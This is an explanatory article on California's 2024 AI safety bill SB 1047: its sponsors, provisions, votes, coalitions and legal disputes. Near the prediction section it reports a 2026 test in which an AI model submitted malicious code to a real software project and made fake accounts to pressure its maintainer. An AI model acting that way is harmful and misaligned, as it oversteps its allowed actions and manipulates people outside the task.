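# The Campaign for California's SB 1047: Its Sponsors, Arguments and Results

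## SB 1047 and its three sponsors

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill about the risk of catastrophe from the most expensive AI models. It would have required developers to test these models for the ability to cause mass casualties or damage on a similar scale, and to write down how they planned to prevent such harm. Developers who were careless would have had to answer to the state's Attorney General. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. Both houses of the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

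Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that proposes or helps draft a bill and then lobbies for it. The legislator who carries the bill, in this case Wiener, is its author. The national press often uses the word "sponsor" differently. Fortune (2024), for example, wrote that Wiener "sponsored" SB 1047.

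### What the final bill required

Nearly every duty in the bill applied only to a "covered model". The version that both houses passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined this as a model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company that fine-tuned an existing covered model (trained it further on new data to change what it does) took on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, which would have risen only with inflation. A cheap model would therefore have stayed outside the law whatever the agency decided.

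The harms in question, which the bill called "critical harms", were of four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
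- other harms to public safety of comparable gravity.

The bill did not hold a developer responsible for harm from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or for harm caused by a combination of programs to which its model had not materially contributed.

The bill required the developer to adopt a written safety and security protocol before training began, covering how it would manage these risks over the model's whole life. The protocol had to set out a testing procedure, explain how the tests allowed for later modification by other people, and state the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and give the Attorney General the full text on request. Before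 release, the developer had to test the model and keep records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The bill held developers to "reasonable care" throughout, a standard from negligence law. A court would have weighed, among other things, how a developer's protocol compared with those of its peers.

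From 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted audit report. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have had 72 hours to report any safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run, the model and any modified versions, but only where it controlled them. Operators of large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off.

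Employees could take concerns to the Attorney General or the state Labor Commissioner, and the developer could not stop them or retaliate. This part of the bill was broader than the rest. It also protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks, and it applied to warnings about any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whether or not it was a covered model.

The Attorney General would enforce the safety duties and could sue for damages, an injunction and civil penalties. A first violation could bring a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and later violations up to 30 percent. For a model just over the threshold, the maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million. The penalties would apply only if a violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or had created an imminent threat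 to public safety.

The remaining part of the bill had little to do with catastrophe. It proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, preferably within the University of California. The final text provided only for a consortium of 14 members to plan the cluster and report on its cost, funding and governance by January 2026, if a later state budget funded the work.

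### From outline to final vote

Wiener released an outline of the idea in September 2023 and introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The tracking site FastDemocracy's copy of the legislative history, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, lists ten amended versions between introduction and passage.

The early bill worked differently. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, describes a scheme based on a "positive safety determination". Before training a model, a developer would decide whether it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities. If it could, it certified this under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and was exempt from most of the other duties. The definition of a covered model had no dollar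 threshold then, and a model could be covered just because it was likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations.

By June the definition included the $100 million threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists the committee's changes that month: it removed the exemption for models that developers had judged safe in advance, placed the new division under a board, and required outside audits from 2028. In August Wiener made further concessions to the industry, and the Assembly passed the amended bill within days.

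| Date (2024) | Stage | For–against |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
| 21 May | Senate floor | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 |
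| 28 August | Assembly floor | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate floor, agreeing to the Assembly's changes | 30–9 |

Published accounts of the last two votes disagree. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, issued by Senator Scott Wiener's office on the day of the Assembly vote, gave the result as 49–15, and that figure has circulated since. The official roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) lists 48 members in favor and 16 against. Some accounts give the Senate's final vote as 29–9, but the legislative history records 30–9. These discrepancies did not affect the outcome, and they matter less than the growth in Senate opposition. One senator voted against the bill in May and nine did in August, after months of organized opposition and after the text had become easier on developers. Newsom then had until 30 September to sign or veto it.

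### The sponsors and what each wanted

The idea for SB 1047 came at least partly from outside its sponsors. The blog Astral Codex Ten, citing anonymous supporters of the bill, traces Wiener's interest to San Francisco gatherings where researchers, founders and activists talked about AI, and to a conversation with a friend of the blog's author. Wiener then sought help. *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill* (Gorrell, 2024) quotes the senior policy counsel of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as saying that the Center for AI Safety set up the fund "partially" because Wiener had been in touch and it wanted a way to do direct policy work.

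Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, founded and directs the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, including human extinction. The Action Fund is its lobbying arm, and Nathan Calvin, the fund's senior policy counsel, spoke for it throughout the campaign. According to Gorrell, the fund helped draft the bill. The text is consistent with this, since its thresholds in training operations and its tests that allow for later fine-tuning reflect knowledge of how developers build these models. The public record does not show who wrote which clause. Hendrycks also had a political reason to want a state law. Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (2024) named him as one of the plan's chief backers and reported that the plan was driven by fear that a second Trump administration might undo the federal government's early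 steps on AI safety.

Encode Justice was a youth organization that Sneha Revanur, its president, founded with other teenagers. Within about four years it had around a thousand young members across every inhabited continent. It worked on both existing and possible future harms from AI. In the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, Revanur described the bill as a set of guardrails for "our generation and future generations" and welcomed the place it gave to young people's views. Sunny Gandhi, the group's vice president of political affairs, made a similar argument in August. Neither identified a clause as Encode's own. Encode seems to have contributed members, energy and a constituency clearly separate from technology companies.

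Economic Security California Action is the state arm of Economic Security Project Action, a progressive group that works on the distribution of wealth and economic power. Its director, Teri Olle, talked about the bill in terms the other sponsors seldom used. In February Olle complained that "a handful of corporate actors" dominated the AI market and praised CalCompute as a way to put the technology to public use, and in August called for holding "Big Tech accountable". Astral Codex Ten credits the group with the idea of CalCompute, which was meant to let academics train socially useful models without raising money from investors.

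The only account of how these aims came to share one bill is a guess by Astral Codex Ten that somebody made a deal and merged two wish lists. The bill's structure makes this believable, since the safety duties and CalCompute are in separate sections that add to separate state codes, and either could have become law without the other. Each side also had some reason to want the other's half. A public cluster gave the safety advocates an answer to the complaint that they were only holding technology back, and legal duties on the largest developers suited a group that distrusted corporate power.

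Of the three sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund kept the most of what it had asked for through the amendments. Early versions of the bill would have required large developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices and not discriminate between customers. That provision, the closest to Olle's worry about market power, is missing from the final text. The final text kept most of the provisions for preventing catastrophes, and CalCompute as a plan that awaited funding.

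### Money and the charge against Hendrycks

The Action Fund was new and small. It was founded in July 2023 and registered to lobby at the federal level that September. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, a summary of its tax filing, lists 2023 revenue of $718,870, all from contributions, spending of $139,139 and two employees. Hendrycks was its unpaid president. The filing's figures predate the bill, so they don't show what the campaign cost, and groups of this legal type don't have to name their donors publicly. More is known about the parent organization's funding. Pirate Wires, a technology news site critical of the bill, put the parent's grants from Open Philanthropy at around $10 million. Open Philanthropy was a large funder close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Critics paid far less attention to the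 finances of Encode Justice and Economic Security.

On 19 July 2024, Pirate Wires (2024) reported that Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sold AI safety tools and had launched publicly that week. The bill would require developers to test their models and submit to audits. Gorrell argued there that Gray Swan's tools seemed well suited to supply the data for those audits, so Hendrycks could profit from a law that his own organization had helped to write.

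Gray Swan replied that it was not an AI compliance auditing company, would not become one, and did not depend on the bill for its business. Hendrycks nevertheless gave up his entire stake, "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict", and stayed on as an unpaid adviser. Astral Codex Ten, which is friendly to Hendrycks, estimates that the stake was worth about $20 million. Hendrycks was also safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and told TIME that he held no equity there and earned $1 a year.

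The charge had some merit. Gray Swan denied that it would be an auditor, but a firm that sells testing tools can gain from a testing law without auditing anybody, and Hendrycks held the stake while the Action Fund was lobbying. The evidence that money shaped the bill is much weaker. The Assembly committee's June amendments added compulsory outside audits, the provision at the center of the complaint, four months after the bill was introduced, although the early bill had already provided for accrediting outside certifiers. Hendrycks also gave up the stake well before the final votes, when the bill still had a good chance of becoming law.

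### The opponents

Trade associations were the first organized opponents. The Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry groups opposed the bill by April, and the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet had joined them by June. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) ran the loudest public campaign against the bill. Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, also opposed it, as did Google, Meta and OpenAI, three of the companies it was most likely to cover. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose startup was backed by a16z, wrote an article against it that politicians later cited. Ron Conway, an investor and one of Newsom's largest donors, reportedly lobbied against it. Several members of Congress from Wiener's own party opposed it too, including Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, who represented San Francisco.

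## The supporters' case and the coalition that made it

The fullest statement of the supporters' case was *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), which appeared on 7 August, three weeks before the last votes. In it, four professors asked Newsom and the leaders of both houses to back the bill. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for research on the neural networks behind modern AI. Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Lawrence Lessig is a Harvard law professor who founded Creative Commons. But Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed the bill.

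### The "bare minimum"

The professors called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed to what the bill left out. Developers would not need a license, and they could train and release models without an agency's approval. They would assess the risks of their own models. They also would not be strictly liable for a catastrophe, so a company that had taken proper precautions would not have to pay just because its model had caused harm.

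The list is accurate but selective. Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, called the bill "sweeping" in *What Comes After SB 1047?* (2024), an article for the newsletter Hyperdimensional. Ball pointed to the new auditing industry and its regulator, and to the customer checks at data centers, which he said had barely come up in public debate. Hinton's own endorsement, on the campaign page *Urge Governor Newsom to sign SB1047 into law*, praised "legislation with real teeth", while the letter called the bill "remarkably light-touch". Both descriptions are partly true, because the bill would have done little to restrict the release of a model, but a careless developer could have faced serious penalties afterwards.

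Some people who wanted regulation thought the bill had become too weak. Rob Eleveld and Jai Jaisimha founded the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that wanted rules on training data. They first saw the bill as a fair-minded effort, but by late August, in *California SB 1047* (2024), they called it a watchdog that the technology lobby had turned into a lapdog.

Self-assessment was the hardest item to defend. Bengio praised it again in Fortune on 15 August, in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024), and in the next paragraph wrote that "we cannot let corporations grade their own homework". The two statements are consistent only because of provisions that the letter did not mention. The developer would judge the risk, but an outside auditor would check its compliance and the Attorney General could sue it.

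### Why the professors wanted a law

The professors admitted that the exact nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but they thought some catastrophic risks could emerge "within years, rather than decades". These included people using AI to attack infrastructure or develop weapons, and autonomous agents taking significant actions without human direction. When investors dismissed these risks as science fiction, the professors replied that companies should then have no objection to being accountable for them.

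That reply is weaker than it sounds, because a company whose models never hurt anyone would still have to pay for tests, audits and lawyers, and guess what a court would count as reasonable care. The better argument is that these burdens are small compared with the potential harm. That argument assumes that the risk is real and that tests can detect it. The professors supported the first assumption with their expert judgment but no test results. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, doubted the second in the podcast episode *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), saying that nobody yet knew which tests would show whether a model could cause a critical harm. Ball, a guest on the same episode, thought that much of the dispute depended on how fast people expected AI to advance.

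Large developers had already promised, at the White House and at a summit in Seoul, to do much of what the bill would require. Bengio and colleagues took these promises as proof that the duties were manageable, though opponents could also take them as proof that no law was necessary. Bengio and colleagues argued that companies with "massive incentives" to cut corners would not reliably keep promises that nobody enforced. Bengio added in Fortune that legal duties would put competitors under the same rules. This is probably the best reason for a careful company to want such a law, since the company would no longer be at a disadvantage to a careless one.

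The professors cited aircraft and medicines, which industry and governments had together made very safe, as models of how regulation could work. They blamed the failures at Boeing on regulators who had let the company police itself. They wrote that AI systems that could cause a catastrophe faced fewer regulations than "sandwich shops or hairdressers". The comparison with aircraft and medicines supports safety law in general better than it supports this bill. In the United States, a regulator must approve a new drug or airliner before anyone can sell it, whereas the professors praised SB 1047 for not requiring such permission.

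Their argument about whistleblowers had the most direct evidence behind it. Much of that evidence came from William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI because they no longer trusted it to develop AI responsibly. In their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* of 22 August 2024, they wrote that OpenAI had demanded that departing employees give up the right ever to criticize it, or risk losing vested equity worth millions of dollars. They also wrote that it had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns and had deployed GPT-4 in India in violation of its own safety procedures. They argued that if a developer did something seriously unsafe, its employees would be the first to know.

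Saunders and Kokotajlo were in open conflict with their former employer, but they knew the company from working there, and Kokotajlo had risked his equity by refusing to sign the agreement. Even critics of the bill found its whistleblower protections reasonable. Frazier had long argued for a right to warn the public about AI risks, and Ball suggested protection for whistleblowers employed by the leading developers as a measure that could pass separately.

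The professors would have preferred a federal law. They looked to California because Congress was gridlocked and the Supreme Court had just ended *Chevron* deference, the rule that courts should accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Without it, agencies had less room to act where Congress had not. Saunders and Kokotajlo added that Congress could still override a California law by passing its own. The professors' pessimism about Congress held up for at least a year. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation* (2025) still described states as filling a void. That summer the US Senate had voted 99–1 against a proposal to stop states from regulating AI.

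### Bengio's answer to Fei-Fei Li

Bengio wrote his Fortune article in reply to one by Fei-Fei Li in the same magazine. Li had called for a "moonshot mentality" in AI development. Bengio agreed, and said that a moonshot needs rigorous safety protocols.

The article went further than the professors' letter on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Bengio had supported open source throughout his career but did not think it was good in all circumstances. He cited an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. The developer's terms of use forbade this, but the developer could not take the model back. Bengio therefore argued that developers of much more capable models should look for dangers before release, and that a democratic process, not the most reckless company, should decide how much risk was acceptable. The argument from irreversibility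 is strong, but it does not settle how a developer could show that an open model was safe enough. Bengio conceded that policy for highly capable open models was a complex problem.

According to a note under the article, Wiener's office had facilitated it, which shows that the senator's staff helped bring expert support into the press during the bill's most difficult month. Bengio had already supported the bill, and the office's involvement does not weaken the article's reasoning.

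### The prediction about the following year

Bengio and colleagues made one forecast specific enough to check. They wrote that dropping the bill's basic measures would be a historic mistake, and that this would become "even more evident within a year" (by 7 August 2025), when companies released the next generation of models.

In September 2024, OpenAI rated a new system as "medium" risk for helping people create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, up from "low" for its previous system. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025 and explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would give serious help to someone trying to make such weapons. In July, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* classed ChatGPT agent as "high" capability in biology and chemistry. The company called this a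 precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The evidence on cyberattacks mostly came after the deadline. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that models completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. In 2026 the concern extended beyond test scores. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) examined a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The test ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, and the institute found that no harm resulted. By then, the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative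 Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) had called reports of AI agents hacking real companies a "warning shot". The legislators behind the statement had written AI safety laws and had an obvious interest in that reading, but the institute's account gives it some independent support.

The professors were right that the risk was growing and roughly right about how fast. Within a year, companies that had ruled out the possibility that their models could give serious help with weapons could no longer do so with confidence. This is the sort of change the professors wanted developers to test for, though it is neither a catastrophe nor proof that an amateur could cause one.

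It is much less clear whether this showed that rejecting SB 1047 was a mistake. Anthropic and OpenAI ran their tests and tightened their safeguards without the bill. Their conduct confirms that the bill's central duties were practicable, but it also gives opponents an example of voluntary commitments working. It shows little about how a less careful company would behave, which was the professors' main worry.

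The bill might also have missed some of these models. A researcher at the RAND Corporation told TIME in June 2024 that no existing system would have met the bill's definition. In October Ball noted that OpenAI's new o1 models led the benchmarks but seemed to fall below the training threshold. OpenAI had improved them largely by giving them more computing power to reason while answering, which the bill did not count. The state's power to lower the threshold later would not have helped with a model that cost less than $100 million. So the later findings strengthen the case for some law of this kind more than for this bill's way of choosing which models to cover.

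### A wider coalition

In the weeks after the professors' letter, support came from people further and further from AI research. Elon Musk endorsed the bill on 26 August. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*, quotes Musk as calling the decision "a tough call" and recalling more than 20 years of advocating AI regulation. The bill was likely to cover Musk's company xAI, so his endorsement might have worked against his own business. Musk was also suing OpenAI, which opposed the bill. Astral Codex Ten valued the endorsement because nobody could easily describe Musk as a Democrat who wanted to smother technology.

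On 9 September, around 120 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a statement supporting the bill. According to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*, the signers included Hinton, who had worked at Google, Jan Leike, a former leader of OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI, and xAI's head of legal. They thought the most powerful models might soon widen access to biological weapons and help people attack critical infrastructure, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers. Their judgment about testing carried weight because they knew the work and some of them worked at companies that were lobbying against the bill, but they were a small part of the industry's workforce.

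Groups with no technical stake came next, and most of them reasoned from experience with other technologies. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) published letters from three of them:

- SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union, with 160,000 members, wrote that it knew AI's dangers "all too well" from deepfake pornography and the theft of performers' likenesses.
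- The National Organization for Women (NOW), the largest feminist organization in the country, argued that the disasters experts feared would fall hardest on vulnerable groups, including women. Its president also saw the bill as part of a broader effort to hold large technology companies accountable.
- Fund Her, a political committee that helps to elect progressive women in California, warned that it would be too late for guardrails once somebody had built an AI that could think independently.

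ParentsTogether Action (2024), which claims to represent more than three million families, wrote to Newsom on 17 September that parents were always "playing catch up" with threats to their children and that the bill was a rare chance to act first. The group also welcomed the investment in public computing. The youth leaders made a similar argument. Encode Justice's founder, Sneha Revanur, and the actor Jason George began their article *Governor Newsom's Chance to Lead on AI Safety* (2024) with social media, whose harms people had understood only when it was too late to undo them.

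Fund Her and NOW drew the same parallel with social media, which became more or less a shared argument across the coalition. The parallel is a good argument against waiting, but it is less useful for judging this bill, because the damage from social media built up over years, while SB 1047 dealt with mass casualties and sudden, large-scale destruction.

The artists' letter came out on 24 September with more than 125 signers, including J.J. Abrams, Shonda Rhimes, Jane Fonda and Pedro Pascal. Newsom had just signed two bills that protected performers from unauthorized digital copies. As the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom...* (2024) reported, the signers thanked him for those laws and argued that SB 1047 was different because it was "about protecting everyone".

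### The September campaign

After the bill passed, its supporters had only Governor Newsom left to persuade. He told the Los Angeles Times that it was the sort of bill where the decision "depends on who the last person on the call was". The SB 1047 coalition gave volunteers the number of the governor's office, the keys to press and a short script in which callers praised Newsom's record on climate change and marriage equality before asking him to sign. Its website also offered a draft tweet, a petition and a sample message for the governor's online form. The coalition deliberately gave no template for letters because it thought unique letters worked best.

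The coalition asked social media influencers for videos as short as 30 seconds. It offered them talking points, a draft script and feedback on the page *Help spread the word!* The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, paid for an advertisement addressed to Newsom with the message "Protect the public. Protect innovation." It also called on its own supporters to act in the last week.

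Some of the celebrities had a record of supporting Newsom that callers could not offer. The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* reported that several signers of the artists' letter had backed him against the 2021 recall attempt, and that Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign. The artists appealed to this support in their letter, reminding the governor, "We voted for you."

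The only figures for the public response come from the sponsors, who reported in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) that more than 4,000 supporters called the governor's office in September and more than 7,000 signed a petition run by the advocacy group Accountable Tech. Nobody outside the campaign seems to have checked either number. Even if accurate, they are modest for a state of about 39 million people, and they suggest that the campaign drew its strength more from prominent people and organizations than from mass participation.

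### Ball's objection to the coalition

Ball thought the September campaign had changed what the bill's supporters stood for. In Hyperdimensional, Ball wrote that Encode Justice had recruited more than a hundred SAG-AFTRA members who knew little about catastrophic risk, and that some of them dismissed it altogether. In Ball's view, they backed the bill because they disliked AI and would support anything that hurt it. Ball's larger fear was that AI safety advocates, whom Ball considered broadly friendly to technology, might join unions and campaigners against disinformation in pushing for much wider regulation.

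Some evidence supports this. The comedian Adam Conover, in a video urging Newsom to sign, described much of the talk of a robot uprising as "fluff and BS and marketing". Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, granted that SAG-AFTRA's letter read as though the union would back almost any law against AI. But Conover also argued that the billionaires who ran the industry were creating real risks and doing too little to prevent them. Someone who believes that can want companies to test their products without expecting a robot uprising. An anonymous contact of the celebrities told The Verge that one of the signers had written the artists' letter and that many had read the whole bill, though someone that close to them was hardly a neutral source.

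The supporters' main answer was that allies need not share a motive. Astral Codex Ten argued that coalition politics "doesn't require perfect agreement", and compared the arrangement to the Western democracies' alliance with the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. Safety testing and whistleblower protections are useful both to someone who fears an engineered pandemic and to someone who distrusts large companies. This is a sound political defense of the coalition, but an actor's signature is not evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe. The campaign still depended on its researchers and the AI companies' own employees for that evidence.

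Not every critic of the industry joined the coalition. Alex Hanna, head of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, complained in KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* that legislators had paid too much attention to existential risk and too little to discrimination. Hanna would have preferred them to consider banning facial recognition in criminal investigations.

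## Disputes over what the bill would do

Much of the argument over SB 1047 in the summer of 2024 was about what the bill meant. Y Combinator wrote a letter opposing it, and Andreessen Horowitz attacked it in podcasts and online. Wiener's *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) answered both firms on 1 July. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August that several of his legal claims did not match the bill's text. On 11 August, Wiener wrote to Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in the US House of Representatives, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). Gandhi's *Setting the Record Straight*, written on behalf of Encode Justice, then answered nine House Democrats, including Lofgren and Pelosi. On 27 September, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, the Washington think tank Brookings published *Misrepresentations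 of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary arguing that opponents had misdescribed the bill in four main ways.

The bill's text kept changing while people argued over what it would do. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists amended versions dated 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August. Some statements that look false were true of an earlier version, and others became true only after a later amendment.

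### Prison for failing to foresee misuse

Y Combinator warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The claim had a basis in the bill's June text, which the Assembly privacy committee printed in its analysis. That text required a senior officer to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that the company was complying. The certificate had to include an assessment of the critical harms the model might cause and the risk that the company's safety protocol would not prevent them.

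Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so a good-faith mistake or a wrong prediction about a model is not perjury.

Andreessen Horowitz conceded that this was "generally correct" but made a better argument, that officers would have to swear to judgments about very uncertain risks and might face criminal liability for leaving out a dire but unlikely outcome. Their lawyers would tell them to list every danger they could think of, which would make the certificates less informative. The firm also complained that developers would have to certify the risks of their products before release, but this seems to have been wrong, since the June text set the first deadline at 30 days after release.

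Brookings agreed with Wiener about the law and added that prosecutors rarely charge perjury because intent is hard to prove. It also noted a warning that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the provision. Y Combinator's version was false. The prediction about padded certificates was plausible, but that problem would have existed without the threat of prison. In August, Wiener replaced the criminal penalty with a civil one. Brookings doubted that the change would make much difference.

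### Startups and fine-tuners

Wiener told the two firms that the bill did not apply to startups, because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. This was nearly true, but the bill did not exempt startups as such, and a young company with enough money could train a covered model. Musk's xAI, founded in 2023, was likely to train one.

Andreessen Horowitz called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" because many AI startups had raised more than that. But the threshold applied to the cost of training one model, not the money a company had raised, and the firm did not name a startup that had spent that much on one. It also argued that the law would soon reach many companies, because three existing models, probably including GPT-4, had been trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations. This misread the bill, which applied that threshold only to fine-tuning a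 model it already covered. The developers of those three models had used the computing power for original training, where the threshold was 10^26.

The firm had a stronger point about the cost of fine-tuning. On 19 July, the law firm Orrick (2024) described the bill's fine-tuning threshold as a number of operations, with no minimum cost. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, fine-tuning at the threshold of 3 × 10^25 would cost about $30 million, far more than most startups could afford. But that cost would fall as computing became cheaper, and from 2027 the planned Frontier Model Division could have changed the threshold.

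Andreessen Horowitz said that the bill put no guardrails on this power. But the Assembly privacy committee had required the Division to follow the scientific literature and accepted standards, and to focus on the models with the greatest risk. The Division also could not change the $100 million figure. Fine-tuners, however, had no dollar threshold to protect them until Wiener added one of $10 million in August.

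The firm's broadest claim was that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. Brookings traced this to a misreading of the word "developer". The bill mentioned lightly modified copies, which it called "covered model derivatives", but placed the duties for them on the company that had trained the original.

### A $2 million example

Suppose a startup spends $2 million fine-tuning an openly released covered model. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the startup can buy 2 × 10^24 operations, one-fifteenth of the fine-tuning threshold.

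Under the July text, the startup would not have counted as a developer. It would not have had to give the state a safety protocol, audit or certificate, although anyone its product injured could still have sued it under ordinary negligence law. Its model would have counted as a derivative. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), derivatives included copies fine-tuned below the threshold. The company that trained the original model would have had to test before release whether such derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and to put reasonable safeguards in place.

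The Assembly privacy committee doubted whether a developer could do this. A leaked description of GPT-4 suggested that OpenAI had trained it on 13 trillion tokens (pieces of text), but OpenAI's guidance implied that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens could begin to change a model's behavior. A developer would therefore have been responsible for changes that other people could make with comparatively little training. For open models, this was a more serious problem than any burden on startups.

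Under the final text, the startup would again have had no duties, since its fine-tuning was below both the computing threshold and the new $10 million threshold. The original developer's position became less clear, apparently because of a drafting mistake. The final text counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this meant that the startup's model was neither a covered model nor a derivative, unless it fell under a separate clause on copies combined with other software. The original developer would still have had to consider cheap fine-tuning, because its tests had to address all kinds of later modifications. But if the startup's model had caused a disaster, the original developer could have argued that the model was not legally a derivative of its own, an argument that was not available under the July text.

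Supporters simplified this part of the bill too. Gandhi wrote that responsibility for an open model passed to anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning it, but the final text also required the fine-tuning to use at least 3 × 10^25 operations. At the prices assumed here, $12 million would not have bought that much computing, so the original developer would have remained responsible.

### Full shutdown and open models

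Fei-Fei Li argued that the shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI, because developers cannot switch off a model that other people have downloaded. Y Combinator said this requirement and the safety tests together could amount to a "de facto ban".

The definition of a full shutdown changed three times in three months. The early June text covered copies on any computer held by the developer or by the operator of a large computing cluster, which could have included an open model running in somebody else's data center. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes an amendment meant to solve this by excluding models released under licenses that the developer did not grant case by case. A simpler definition replaced it on 20 June, under which a full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model, "a covered model" itself, and all derivatives "controlled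 by a developer".

The July text did not clearly end the duty once a model left the developer's possession, although Wiener told the firms that it made this "crystal clear". As Andreessen Horowitz pointed out, the words about control applied only to derivatives, so the duty seemed to cover every original model wherever it was. Brookings found the text ambiguous, because an unmodified copy counted as a derivative and a downloaded model is a copy. Wiener still told Lofgren on 11 August that the bill was clear. Later that month he amended it to match the intention he had described all along, so that the duty applied only to "a covered model controlled by a developer".

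Andreessen Horowitz also feared that hackers could exploit a kill switch the way they could exploit a backdoor in encryption. That would be a serious flaw if developers had to build the switch into the model, but the Assembly committee had rewritten the definition so that developers could put it in the hardware that trained or ran the model. The firm's other objection was that nobody could know before training whether a model would be covered. This is hard to believe of a training run that costs $100 million, since a company would have to plan the computing power and budget in advance.

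The final wording resolved the concern about the kill switch but not the larger worry about open models. Brookings noted that a determined person could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If a company released a dangerous model knowing this, a jury might decide that it had not taken reasonable care. Wiener pointed to a planned advisory council on open-source AI as a protection, but the council could not have shielded a developer from such a lawsuit. The bill would have made open release of the most capable models legally riskier without banning it, though ordinary negligence law might already have created some of that risk.

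### "Proof" of safety and reasonable assurance

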